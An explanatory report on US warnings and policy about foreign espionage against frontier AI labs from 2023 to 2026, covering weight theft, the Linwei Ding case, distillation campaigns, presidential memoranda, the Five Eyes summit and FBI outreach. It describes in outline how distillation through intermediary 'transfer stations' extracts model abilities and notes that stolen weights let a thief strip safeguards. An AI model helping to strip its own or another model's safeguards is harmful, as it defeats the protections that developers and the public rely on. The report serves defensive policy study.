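# US government warnings and policy on espionage against AI labs, 2023 to 2025

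## What can be stolen from an AI lab and who protects it

Between 2023 and 2025 the United States government publicly warned that foreign states, above all China, would try to steal American artificial intelligence (AI), and it began giving its agencies duties to prevent this. The likely targets were the frontier AI labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The United States had decades of experience protecting weapons laboratories and defence contractors through counterintelligence, the work of detecting and stopping foreign intelligence services and those acting for them. Those practices did not suit the AI labs well, because the labs are private companies that do mostly unclassified work and sell access to their models to customers around the world.

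### What a foreign state would want

The obvious target is a model's weights, the numbers it learns during training. Producing them takes months of computing in very large data centres, but they are stored as a set of files. Anyone who copies the files can run the model, given enough chips, and can also train it further or remove its safeguards. Senators Jim Banks and Chuck Grassley wrote to nine AI companies that losing weights to China would be more like losing a finished product than a blueprint, in a letter that Banks's office published in *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (2026).

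Stolen model weights are most useful in the months before rivals catch up, whereas knowing how a lab trained the model may help a rival with every later model. This know-how includes the choice of training data, changes to algorithms that reduce the computing needed, the training code, and knowledge of which experiments failed. Some of it is written down, but much of it is in the heads of staff, and a foreign company can often get that part by offering them jobs.

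Hardware is a target too. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Linwei Ding copied more than two thousand pages from Google's network between about May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described Google's own AI chips, a network card for fast communication inside its supercomputers, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one machine. A company needs technology like this to train a model at Google's scale.

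President Biden's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), or NSM-25, coined the term "critical technical artifacts" for the most sensitive items. These are pieces of information, usually specific to one model or a group of related models, that would substantially lower the cost of recreating, obtaining or using the model's capabilities for anyone other than its developer. Under current methods, model weights always qualify, and training data and code qualify in some cases. The test is how much money and effort a thief would save, so an item can qualify even if no one has marked it secret. General know-how fits the definition less well because it rarely belongs to a single model. Apparently for this reason, the memorandum's instructions to the government's foreign-investment committee list training techniques, algorithmic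 improvements and hardware advances alongside the artifacts.

### Four ways in

Hacking is the route that most people think of. CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity vendor, reported in June 2026 that China-linked hackers had been the biggest espionage threat to technology companies over the past year, according to Claims Journal's *Chinese Hackers Pose Biggest Espionage Threat to Tech Firms, CrowdStrike Says* (2026). The firm attributed more than 58% of state-sponsored attacks on technology companies to them (Washington Times, 2026). That figure covers only the intrusions CrowdStrike could see and attribute, in an industry much wider than the few AI labs. Morris's *Chinese Hackers Are Running AI Inside Stolen Networks* reports a more relevant claim from Google, that one China-linked group it has tracked since 2023 had targeted proprietary AI research in North America. Targeting the research does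 not mean the group obtained it, and China's embassy rejected the hacking allegations.

Insider threat is the risk that someone with authorised access steals, leaks or sabotages. The method can be ordinary. Ding uploaded the files to a personal account on Google's own cloud service. It can also be hard to tell what a copy is for. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026) reported that Ding's lawyer told the jury Ding never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents. Prosecutors pointed to the AI company he was founding in China.

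Investment and joint research are slower and usually start out lawful. An investor may ask for technical details before investing or for a board seat afterwards, and a research partner may get shared code. NSM-25 lists both among the techniques that foreign competitors have used, along with insiders and hacking. It also describes a grey zone, in which a foreign government requires companies to transfer technology or keep data inside its borders.

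The remaining route is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer sends many questions to a strong model through the provider's product, collects the answers, and trains its own model to give similar ones. The developer doesn't need access to the weights, and its model imitates only some of the original's abilities. Developers routinely use distillation legitimately, often on their own models. The dispute is about using it at scale in violation of the provider's terms. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused China-based actors of "industrial-scale" campaigns in April 2026.

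In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI made the accusation in much more detail in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), naming DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies wrote that these companies had extracted billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from American models, partly through "transfer stations", a grey market of go-betweens that hide where a request comes from. Some details are questionable. The agencies listed GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek supposedly drew on by mid-2025, but those models came out in August and September of that year. The agencies also judged only that the Chinese government was likely aware of the campaigns, not that it ran them.

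### What the agencies can do for a company

Six parts of the federal government matter most here. A private company is free to turn down much of what they can offer.

- The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) investigates thefts, and can give a defensive briefing, a private warning to a likely target about who may attack it and how.
- The National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign communications, can share what it learns about foreign hackers and publish technical advice through its AI Security Center, the office that works on the security of AI systems.
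- The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) coordinates the US intelligence agencies and can push threats to AI labs up their list of priorities, though a company will mostly feel this through other agencies.
- The Department of Homeland Security, through its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), sends out alerts and can help a company test its defences or recover from a break-in if the company asks.
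- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that used to be the US AI Safety Institute, tests models for security risks by agreement with their developers.
- The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of agencies under the Treasury's chairmanship, reviews foreign investments, can set conditions on them, and can send a deal to the president, who may block it.

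The FBI and CFIUS can compel people and companies to act, but only in narrow circumstances. The FBI can search and arrest once it has evidence of a crime, but that may be too late for stolen weights, because no court can make a foreign state delete a file. CFIUS can act before a theft, but only when a foreign investor wants a stake. None of the six has a general power to tell a lab how it must guard its weights.

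### Why the rules for defence contractors do not reach the labs

A company that builds missiles or radar for the Pentagon accepts security duties with the contract. If it handles classified material, it needs a government clearance for its premises and for the staff who see the material, and it must report suspicious contacts. If it handles sensitive but unclassified government information, its computer networks must meet set standards. These duties depend on whether a company handles government information, not on how powerful its technology is or whether a foreign state wants it.

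A lab trains its main models with private money and for commercial sale, so their weights generally fall into neither category. Even a lab with a defence contract has to protect only what the contract covers, which might be a copy of the model on a classified network. The original stays on commercial servers under whatever protection the company has chosen. Biden's NSM-25 noted that the recent shift in AI had happened mostly outside government, and it set a policy of offering companies "appropriate Government assistance" where necessary.

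Trade-secret law gives AI labs some incentive to guard their information, because it protects only owners who took reasonable measures to keep their secrets. But measures that satisfy a court in a dispute with a former employee may be no obstacle to an intelligence service.

The most likely way to extend the contractor model is through government purchasing. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) lists section 1513, which directs the Defense Department to develop physical and cybersecurity requirements for the AI it buys. In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects parts of President Trump's 2026 memorandum on AI in national security to end up in government contracts as well. These requirements apply only to companies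 that want to sell to the government. They could still matter a good deal, since a lab that has built a more secure system for one customer may find it easier to use that system for everything.

### How much force each measure has

Officials have used seven kinds of instrument against AI theft, and the weaker ones are easy to overestimate. A speech can change what companies and agencies pay attention to, but it binds nobody, and its effect fades as attention does. An advisory is a written warning with recommendations. In the September 2026 advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI urged labs to watch for suspicious accounts, subtly degrade their answers to suspected distillers, and share intelligence with one another. A lab can ignore these recommendations without breaking the law. Advisories have no expiry date, but they become outdated unless the agencies update them.

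A presidential memorandum is an order to government officials. Biden addressed NSM-25 to cabinet secretaries, agency heads and White House staff, and President Trump addressed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) to a similar group. Neither memorandum was addressed to a company. NSM-25's closing provisions required agencies to act only as far as the law and their budgets allowed, and gave nobody outside government a right to sue if agencies failed to act. NSM-25 also had a classified annex, so the public has seen only part of what Biden ordered.

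Trump rescinded NSM-25 on 5 June 2026 and replaced it with NSPM-11, according to Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026). The aim of keeping foreign states away from American models remained. The new memorandum directs agencies to guard frontier models and the data centres that run them, according to Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026).

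An executive order binds officials, and a later president can easily revoke it. It can bind companies only where Congress has given the president power over them. Biden's order of 30 October 2023 used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to require reports from AI developers. Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office, but NSM-25, which Biden issued to carry out a section of it, stayed in force for another sixteen months. Trump's own order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary framework for assessing what frontier models can do in cyber operations, according to Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026).

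An action plan, such as the AI Action Plan of July 2025, lists what an administration intends to do. It does not bind anyone outside government, and its implementation by agencies depends on orders, budgets and the interest of the officials in charge. It lapses when the administration loses interest or leaves office.

A 2025 House bill would have required the NSA to write an AI Security Playbook, a set of strategies for protecting advanced AI from theft. A bill has no legal force until both chambers of Congress pass it and the president signs it or Congress overrides his veto. It dies if this does not happen before the two-year Congress ends.

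A statute binds whomever Congress names in it. The criminal law on trade secrets applies to everyone, while section 6601 of the defence act of December 2025 directs only the head of the NSA to develop guidance on defending AI against theft and sabotage by foreign states. It does not require the labs to follow that guidance. Statutes last until Congress repeals them, unless they have an expiry date. The 2015 law that set up a voluntary channel for companies and the government to exchange information on cyber threats expired on 30 January 2026. Congress was still considering its renewal that April, according to the Congressional Research Service.

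### What the public record shows

A San Francisco jury convicted Ding on 29 January 2026 of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which is the theft of trade secrets meant to benefit a foreign government or its agents. An FBI official called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges. On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria upheld the theft counts but threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding intended or knew that he would benefit China's government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (quoted in Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). On 1 September he sentenced Ding to a year in prison less one day (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing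 AI trade secrets*, 2026). Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). In October the State Department nevertheless sanctioned his company and four entities of the Chinese investment firm MiraclePlus. It acted under a 2023 statute that requires sanctions for significant thefts of trade secrets, according to VOA Chinese's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026).

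No theft of a frontier model's weights by a foreign state appears to have been publicly confirmed as of early December 2026. Ding took designs and software. The agencies' September advisory is about querying models, and the senators, who had good reason to cite a theft of weights in their April letter, cited Ding instead. The lack of a confirmed case is fairly weak evidence that no such theft has happened, because a careful intruder may leave few traces, a company has commercial reasons to keep quiet, and the government may classify what it knows. The senators asked each company whether it had any policy of telling the government if it suspected a foreign actor had copied its weights.

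| Date | Measure | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Security chiefs of the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warn of Chinese theft at a public summit | Speech |
| 30 October 2023 | Biden's order on AI; Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025 | Executive order |
| 24 October 2024 | NSM-25; Trump rescinded it on 5 June 2026 | Presidential memorandum |
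| 2025 | House proposal for an AI Security Playbook | Bill |
| July 2025 | AI Action Plan | Action plan |
| December 2025 | Section 6601, on NSA security guidance | Statute |
| 23 April 2026 | Kratsios accuses China-based actors of industrial-scale distillation | White House memo, as a warning |
| 2 June 2026 | Trump's order on AI innovation and security | Executive order |
| 5 June 2026 | NSPM-11, in place of NSM-25 | Presidential memorandum |
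| 8 September 2026 | NSA, CISA and FBI name six Chinese companies over distillation | Advisory |
| 19 October 2026 | Sanctions on five Chinese entities over the Ding case | Action under a 2023 statute |

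## Warning the public: the Five Eyes summit of October 2023

On 17 October 2023, the domestic security chiefs of the Five Eyes countries appeared together in public for the first time, at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, and accused the Chinese government of stealing technology on a scale never seen before. Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, convened the group, which included Mike Burgess of Australia, Ken McCallum of Britain's MI5, David Vigneault of Canada and Andrew Hampton of New Zealand. Condoleezza Rice, Hoover's director and a former secretary of state, asked the questions, and the Hoover Institution (2023) published the transcript.

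### Who the audience was

The panel opened the FBI's Emerging Technology and Securing Innovation Security Summit. More than 450 people attended, according to The Stanford Daily's *‘Unprecedented response to unprecedented threat’* (2023). CBS News' *Global intelligence leaders warn against China's technology theft* reported that the chiefs also met privately with 15 top Silicon Valley executives. It did not name them, so it is unclear whether any came from a frontier AI lab.

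Officials gave slightly different accounts of whom they wanted to reach. New Zealand's security service, NZSIS, wrote in *Five Eyes summit promotes secure innovation* (2023) that the purpose was to update private-sector executives on the threat. A year later, the Government of Canada's *Five Eyes intelligence partners launch shared security advice initiative for tech companies* (2024) gave the objective as alerting "civil society". Officials could have briefed executives in private, so the decision to appear on stage makes more sense if they wanted to reach a wider audience.

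Wray explained that decision by saying that the chiefs met all the time, but an unprecedented threat called for an unprecedented meeting. McCallum's reason was more practical. According to the BBC's *MI5 head warns of 'epic scale' of Chinese espionage*, MI5 used to concentrate on government secrets but now wanted to warn tens of thousands of British companies. Many were small firms that had never dealt with a security service, and MI5 could not visit them all. Wray said American start-ups had a similar problem. Somewhere between "four guys in a garage" and a thriving business, he said, a company's technology becomes interesting to China before its security has caught up.

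Wray and McCallum had given a similar warning on a smaller scale in July 2022, when they spoke to business leaders at MI5's headquarters in London. Wray said that China was a more serious threat to Western companies than many sophisticated businesspeople realised, according to the South China Morning Post's *Directors of FBI and Britain’s MI5 raise fresh alarms about Chinese spying*. The California summit involved more officials but was unluckily timed, coming ten days after Hamas attacked Israel. RUSI's *Clear Five-Eyed Focus Needed on Communist Espionage and Subterfuge*, a commentary that favoured more campaigns of this kind, noted that the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East had overshadowed the subject.

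### What the chiefs claimed

Burgess made the broadest claim, calling China's theft of intellectual property and acquisition of expertise the "most sustained, scaled, and sophisticated" in human history. He accepted that all nations spy and that China was entitled to innovate. He objected to the Chinese government first stealing a technology and then using academic exchanges, joint ventures and company purchases to acquire the people who know how to make it work. Much of that second step is legal, which is partly why he wanted companies and universities to watch for it. Burgess did not explain the basis for his historical comparison, which is best read as a professional's judgement. As an example of the threat, he said his service had uncovered a plot the previous month to plant an academic at a prestigious Australian research institution to steal secrets, the Taipei Times (2023) reported.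 He did not name the institution or the academic.

Wray said that China's hacking programme was bigger than those of all other major nations combined. He did not say whether he was counting hackers, money or break-ins. He said China was hard to counter because it combined hacking with human spies, recruited insiders and apparently harmless investments. According to the BBC, he also told reporters that the FBI had more than 2,000 current investigations linked to China and had at one point been opening a new one every 12 hours.

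That number does not support Wray's statement that the threat had grown in recent years, because he had already given a figure of more than 2,000 in June 2020, as Axios (2020) reported. However, a steady total can hide many cases opening and closing. It is also unclear what the number covers. Wray told CBS about roughly 2,000 investigations "just related to" the Chinese government's efforts to steal information, which should be a smaller category than everything linked to China.

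McCallum described a shift in risk toward university researchers, promising start-ups and the small companies that grow out of university research. He also gave the most detailed figures, though in interviews rather than on stage. MI5 had seen suspected Chinese agents approach more than 20,000 people in Britain through professional networking sites such as LinkedIn, double its previous figure. In the past year it had also seen more than 20 cases of Chinese companies considering or attempting to gain access to sensitive British technology through investment or other means that hid China's role. Neither figure measures how often these efforts succeeded.

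The estimate most relevant to AI labs came from outside the panel. Newser's *Spy Chiefs in 5 Nations Sound Warning on China* quotes a New York Times report that FBI officials thought more than half of Chinese espionage aimed at American technology took place in the San Francisco Bay Area, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters. This would help explain the choice of venue. But the quoted passage gives no method for the estimate. Officials might have been counting victims, suspects or the FBI's own cases, and the number of cases depends partly on where the FBI looks. The estimate also covers every kind of technology, and the region has many chip designers and biotech companies.

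Vigneault said China had passed legislation to force "any person of Chinese origin anywhere in the world" to support its intelligence service. He was referring to China's National Intelligence Law of 2017. *China’s intelligence law and the country’s future intelligence competitions*, a Government of Canada study published by Vigneault's own agency, quotes Article 14 of that law, which lets intelligence bodies request help from "relevant organs, organisations, and citizens". The article does not list Canadian or American citizens of Chinese descent. Four months before the summit, the National Counterintelligence and Security Center (2023), a part of ODNI, issued an even narrower warning that Chinese laws might compel Chinese nationals employed locally by US firms to help.

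China can put pressure on people abroad without any legal basis. Wray said that after a student at an American university praised the Tiananmen Square protesters, the security services visited the student's family in China within a day. People with relatives in China face this risk whatever their ancestry or passport, but it is quite different from a legal duty on everyone of Chinese origin. Still, Computer Weekly's *Five Eyes chiefs warn of Chinese spying campaign to steal high-tech secrets* reported Vigneault's version as fact.

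### How much of it was about AI

When Rice asked which technologies foreign states most wanted, Wray listed AI, quantum technology, biotechnology, robotics and autonomy. He then focused on AI, mainly its misuse. He said AI was currently most dangerous in raising "junior varsity" offenders to varsity level, but would soon make the experts more dangerous too. Criminals and spies could use it to find weaknesses in software, write code to exploit them and compose more convincing phishing messages. They could also use it to imitate a child's voice in a call to parents about a fake kidnapping.

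Wray spent one sentence on the theft of AI, saying that America leads the world in the technology and so "the Chinese are keenly interested in stealing our AI". He then said that China had already stolen more personal and corporate data than any other nation, and warned that AI could help it exploit that data and hack more effectively. In his account, this was the main harm from stolen AI. He did not discuss what a stolen model would be worth to a rival developer, or how much research it would save a foreign lab.

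The others said little about AI theft specifically. McCallum worried that AI would give adversaries "new access to dangerous knowledge", and he described how MI5 used AI to search thousands of hours of recordings from hidden microphones. Burgess talked about public unease over facial recognition. NPSA's *Five Eyes launches the Five Principles of Secure Innovation* reproduces a written statement in which McCallum came closer to the subject, saying that states that led in AI, quantum computing and synthetic biology would "have the power to shape all our futures".

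Nobody on the panel described a case of stolen AI, gave a figure for such thefts or named a lab that China had targeted. Nobody mentioned model weights, which need different protection from chip designs or training methods. Some of these omissions have innocent explanations. ChatGPT was less than a year old, and the agencies may have had few AI cases, or only classified ones. Linwei Ding had finished copying Google's chip files about six months earlier, but prosecutors had not yet charged him. CBS illustrated the damage with a wind turbine technology company that had laid off nearly 700 workers after a Chinese firm stole from it. The FBI had also discussed AI threats with reporters on a press call that July. The panel would have told a frontier lab's head of security little beyond the fact that China was interested in American AI, which he or she had very likely assumed already.

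### The five principles

The chiefs also released advice. When Rice asked to hear it, McCallum referred the audience to the website and said that reciting the list was probably not the best use of her time. NZSIS's *Five Principles to Secure Innovation* sets out what a company should do under each heading. The text does not mention AI, so the right-hand column below applies it to an imaginary twenty-person company that trains its own models.

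| Principle | What a company should do | What this could mean for a small AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Know the threats | Learn the main routes: insiders, hacking, physical access, travel, investment, foreign laws and suppliers | Work out who would want its models or methods, and which route would be easiest for them |
| Secure your business environment | Give a board member responsibility for security, identify critical assets, protect them and plan for incidents | Decide whether the weights, the training code or customers' data matter most, then limit and log access to them |
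| Secure your products | Build in security from the start, and manage intellectual property and expertise | Watch for customers who use the product to copy the model, and record which methods are secret |
| Secure your partnerships | Check investors, suppliers and collaborators, share information deliberately and put protections in contracts | Find out where an investor's money comes from before showing unpublished results, and vet the cloud provider that holds the weights |
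| Secure your growth | Prepare for export controls, foreign laws and travel, screen recruits and train staff | Check researchers before they get access to the weights, and keep the weights off laptops that go abroad |

This advice is sensible for a start-up with no security staff, and most of it costs little. It is much less useful to a frontier lab, which probably has a security team already and needs to know how to keep a well-funded intelligence service away from a particular set of files. The agencies deliberately set a modest standard. McCallum said it would be "a false victory" to make the average start-up as hard a target as MI5, because the effort would stifle the openness that makes start-ups productive. Hampton added that agencies like his could no longer prescribe steps to private companies.

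The principles came from Secure Innovation, a British campaign that MI5's protective-security arm and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had developed with technology companies. All five countries adopted the campaign on 28 October 2024, and ODNI's *Five Eyes Launch Shared Security Advice Campaign for Tech Startups* (2024) announced the American edition. According to the US guide, as quoted by MeriTalk, protecting everything against every threat "is not possible", particularly for small companies with limited resources, so companies should decide what matters most and start there.

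The American edition, the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Secure Innovation*, is far more concrete than the original page of principles. It advises companies to ask about a potential partner's links to foreign militaries, its source of funds, and any law that could force it to share data. It also advises them to keep their most sensitive systems separate from those that outsiders and the rest of the staff can reach. A non-disclosure agreement, the guide warns, may help after an incident but is unlikely to stop someone with hostile intent. It suggests checking recruits' identity, employment history, and criminal and financial records, and lists signs that an employee may be turning against the company, such as debt or conflicts at work. Staff may also be approached through foreign recruitment schemes. *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (2025), a report by the Washington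 technology-policy think tank ITIF, describes economic espionage as a significant part of the Thousand Talents Program, which China launched in 2008 to entice scientists to bring their research there.

The guide has a separate part for investors. It suggests that they ask whether the board discusses security and whether the company has identified its most valuable assets, and that they consider writing security requirements into the funding agreement. Investors may be better placed than the government to get a start-up to act, because a founder who can ignore an agency's advice without immediate consequences may still have to meet a condition of funding.

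There is little evidence that companies have adopted the guidance. The only figure on uptake that McCallum gave at the summit was for an older British campaign aimed at universities. In a survey, 84% of those that received that campaign's guidance said they had changed how they made decisions, but they were reporting on their own behaviour to the service that wrote the guidance. Sharwood (2024), in the technology publication The Register, noted that each country had produced its own version and doubted that "PDF checklists" would change the habits of fast-moving start-ups. He mentioned OpenAI among the companies with early security troubles. ODNI has since archived the website that carries the American edition and no longer updates it.

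### China's reply

Liu Pengyu, the spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington, responded at once that China was committed to protecting intellectual property and rejected "groundless allegations and smears". On 23 October a CNN reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry whether China was running a global espionage campaign. Its spokesperson, Mao Ning, said the accusation had no factual basis. She called the Five Eyes the world's biggest intelligence organisation and said the United States spied indiscriminately on other countries, including its allies, according to the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on October 23, 2023* (2023).

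The chiefs were complaining about theft that helps companies compete, and Burgess had granted that all nations spy. The charge of hypocrisy therefore has less force against them than against someone who objects to all spying. China had accepted the distinction between spying and commercial theft in 2015, when Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would carry out or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial advantage, according to The Record's *Five Eyes intelligence chiefs warn of ‘sharp rise’ in commercial espionage* (2023). Mao did not address the distinction in her answer, though she had very few specific allegations to respond to.

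After the American advisory of September 2026 named six Chinese AI companies, Mao again spoke of unfounded accusations and smears, and added that China's AI was the product of self-reliance, according to The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*. Because the ministry denies vague and specific accusations in nearly the same words, its denials are poor evidence of whether the accusations are true.

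### What independent researchers doubted

Outside researchers mostly accepted that China spied a great deal, but Moon (2023) reported in *Five Eyes security alliance warn of ‘unprecedented’ Chinese spying* that experts were unsure how much this had harmed the United States. She cited the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, which had counted 224 known incidents of Chinese espionage in the country since 2000, 69% of them reported after Xi Jinping came to power.

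That is about ten incidents a year. A new FBI investigation every 12 hours would come to about 730 a year. Neither number is a good estimate of actual thefts. Many investigations presumably end without proof, while the public count misses thefts that victims never noticed or governments kept secret. CSIS, the think tank that compiled the count, says it also leaves out spying on American firms inside China and more than 1,200 lawsuits over intellectual property. The actual number could lie almost anywhere between the two, and the chiefs gave no information that would narrow the range.

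A researcher at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, had raised a related objection to earlier warnings from American officials. He looked at the people behind cases of economic espionage and trade-secret theft and found that most had no connection to national security. One couple, for example, had conspired to steal secrets about childhood cancer research. He argued that the national security establishment "needs to justify its worry with systematic evidence". Court cases are a skewed sample, because a professional intelligence service is harder to catch than an employee with a side business. But that skew doesn't show that the officials' claims are right, and it is a reason for them to publish better evidence.

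### Whether the warning was worth making

The best argument for a public warning is that it can reach a founder whom no agent would ever visit. It also costs the government little and needs no security clearances. It may also help a chief technology officer who wants money for access controls, since he or she can tell the board that five governments are making the same case. McCallum seemed to have this in mind when he told CBS that leaders of advanced technology companies would be "reckless" with their shareholders' capital if they ignored the threat. How often executives have used the warning this way is unknown, and it probably mattered less at the largest AI labs than at companies where nobody had yet raised the subject.

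Deterrence is a weaker argument for the public warning. Ahmed Banafa, a cybersecurity expert at San José State University, told ABC7 News that the summit sent a message to anyone trying to steal technology or place spies inside companies. But the chiefs threatened no penalty, and stronger measures had disappointed before. Five years after the agreement between Obama and Xi, the FBI was investigating more than 1,000 cases of intellectual property theft associated with China, though not all of them necessarily involved hacking. Fifteen months after he and Wray issued a joint warning in London, McCallum reported a "sharp rise" in aggressive attempts at theft.

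Despite these benefits, the public warnings risked casting suspicion on people of Chinese origin. Wray stressed that the threat was the Chinese government and not Chinese Americans, who were often its victims, and the other chiefs agreed. Vigneault also warned against stigmatising anyone, but earlier in the same conversation he had said that Chinese law bound every person of Chinese origin. An employer who believed him would have a reason to distrust a colleague because of her ancestry. The Committee of 100 (2021), an organisation of prominent Chinese Americans, had already told Congress that the Justice Department's approach to Chinese espionage was damaging innocent people's lives.

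The vagueness was also a drawback, and it was partly avoidable. In June 2026 the same five services issued a joint notice about Chinese military intelligence recruiting through job sites. The notice described how officers or their associates pose as staff of consultancies, think tanks or recruitment firms, Insurance Journal (2026) reported. People could compare this with messages they had received, and reporters at ICIJ, an international network of investigative journalists, found that it matched recent approaches to them from two supposed consultancies. The services gave away no sources by describing the technique, and in 2023 they could probably have said something similar about how outsiders approached AI researchers, if they knew.

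Some of the most persuasive evidence will always be too sensitive to present in public. Vigneault said that agencies had to give companies concrete examples because it was "not enough to cry wolf" (Hoover's transcript mistakenly attributes this answer to Wray). He described a Canadian business leader who did not know that the company's components were guiding Russian drones in Ukraine. Canada's intelligence service had learned this with Ukrainian help, and it had to find a way to share classified information before it could tell the company privately.

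## Warning the companies: FBI outreach and White House briefings

An official can tell a company privately that a particular foreign group is after its research, which would be hard to do in a public speech. In 2023 the FBI said it was in regular contact with AI companies, and a White House official said the government had briefed the leading ones, but neither revealed much about what the companies were told. The most specific warnings on the public record date from 2026 and concern distillation.

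### How a warning reaches a company

A lab's first contact is usually an agent from the nearest FBI field office, which for OpenAI and Anthropic is San Francisco. The agent gets to know the security staff and talks in general terms about who steals technology and how. Little of this is secret, and a large lab may learn nothing new from it. The main benefit is that each side knows whom to call when there is an incident.

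A defensive briefing is more specific, because officials give one when they have reason to think a particular company is at risk. They might name a hacking group, describe the job offers it sends to engineers, or supply internet addresses it has used. The company can then search its records for those addresses and warn the engineers. If officials say only that China is interested in the company, its security staff have nothing to search for. Officials also normally don't say how they got the information, so the company can't judge how reliable it is.

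Officials can share classified details only with people who hold security clearances, and those people can't repeat them to the engineers who run the company's systems unless the agency prepares an unclassified version. A head of security could leave a briefing knowing that the company should change something but unable to explain why.

Many industries also have a group that passes warnings to its members. These groups reach many companies cheaply but don't filter the warnings much. For example, WaterISAC's *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) relayed the September 2026 advisory on distillation to water utilities, few of which have frontier models.

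Through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the frontier labs can compare what each has seen on its own systems, which the government may not know. However, because they are competitors, they risk breaking antitrust law when they exchange information. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* cites a Bloomberg report of April 2026 that the labs shared little about distillation because they were unsure what the law allowed. In 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission settled a similar worry about cybersecurity by stating that antitrust law should not be a roadblock to legitimate sharing. Just Security's contributor, whose organisation had asked the two agencies for equivalent guidance on distillation, thought that narrow exchanges would probably survive a legal challenge but that cautious company lawyers would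 slow them down.

Anyone can read a published advisory, including the people it accuses, so the agencies include only what they are willing to reveal. The NSA, CISA and FBI marked their September 2026 advisory "TLP:CLEAR", which lets recipients share a document with anyone, so a lab could send it to its cloud provider or to staff abroad. Agencies also use advisories to request information. The American Hospital Association's *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (2026) reproduces one in which officials asked victims to contact an FBI field office or the bureau's online complaint centre. They wanted the time and place of the incident, the type of activity, the equipment involved and the name of someone to call.

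### What officials said in 2023

On 28 July 2023 FBI officials held a conference call with reporters about AI. A senior official said that foreign actors were increasingly targeting American companies, universities and government research facilities for algorithms, data expertise and computing infrastructure, according to CyberScoop's *FBI warns of broad AI threats facing tech companies and the public*. They used both illegal methods and legal ones, such as commercial investment. The official stressed that American researchers were among the things adversaries needed most, and that foreign states were using "lucrative as well as diverse means" to recruit them. This was probably the most useful part of the call for a lab, since a company may treat the loss of a researcher to a foreign rival as a recruiting matter and never tell its security team.

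The FBI official named two main risks, neither of them theft, according to The Record's *FBI warns of adversaries using AI in influence campaigns, cyberattacks*. One was the misuse of AI to help with other operations. The other was "model misalignment", by which the official meant someone steering AI software toward bad results while a company was building or running it. (AI researchers use the term for a model that pursues goals its developers did not intend.) The official declined to rank the dangers and said the bureau had not yet brought any AI-related case to court. Officials told reporters they were giving their general view of the threat, not reacting to recent events, according to The Standard's *FBI warns about China theft of US AI technology*.

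Two days before the call, Wray had told an FBI cybersecurity conference in Atlanta that AI was "perfectly suited to allow China to profit from its past and current misconduct". He reasoned that building models takes innovation and a lot of data, both of which American officials say China has been stealing. The argument is stronger for innovation than for data, because language models learn mostly from text and stolen personal records would do little to improve them. A spy could, however, use AI to search those records for people to recruit.

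The official on the July call also said that the FBI had a "productive and ongoing relationship" with AI-related companies. This is the bureau's description of its own work, and the press accounts give no company names, number of meetings or examples of a warning that helped. It is good evidence of some contact but shows little about how much the companies benefited.

Anne Neuberger, then the senior White House official for cybersecurity and emerging technology, told CyberScoop that the government had given leading AI firms defensive cybersecurity briefings about their "data models" (presumably the AI models themselves), particularly as the firms moved away from open-source models and closed off access. The timing makes sense, because a company that stops publishing its weights has something new to protect, and its security may still date from when the weights were public.

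Neuberger's remark is the clearest public evidence that the government was privately warning AI labs more than a year before NSM-25, but it is a single sentence from one official. CyberScoop did not report which firms attended, which agency briefed them, or whether any attendee had a security clearance. The briefings could have covered a specific hacking group's interest in a specific lab, or only general advice on good practice. None of the firms appears to have published its own account.

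### Later outreach and the people to do it

The FBI's later public statements gave more detail about recruitment. According to the law firm Steptoe, Roman Rozhavsky, the head of the FBI's Counterintelligence and Espionage Division, described in a 2026 video how foreign intelligence officers and their proxies approach Americans online. They pose as consulting companies, sometimes with AI-generated personas, and first pay for something harmless, such as a research paper, then later ask for proprietary information. Others take remote jobs at American companies under stolen identities, with help from accomplices in the United States. Rozhavsky was addressing every industry, including agriculture, and said the bureau was ready to work with any company that came forward.

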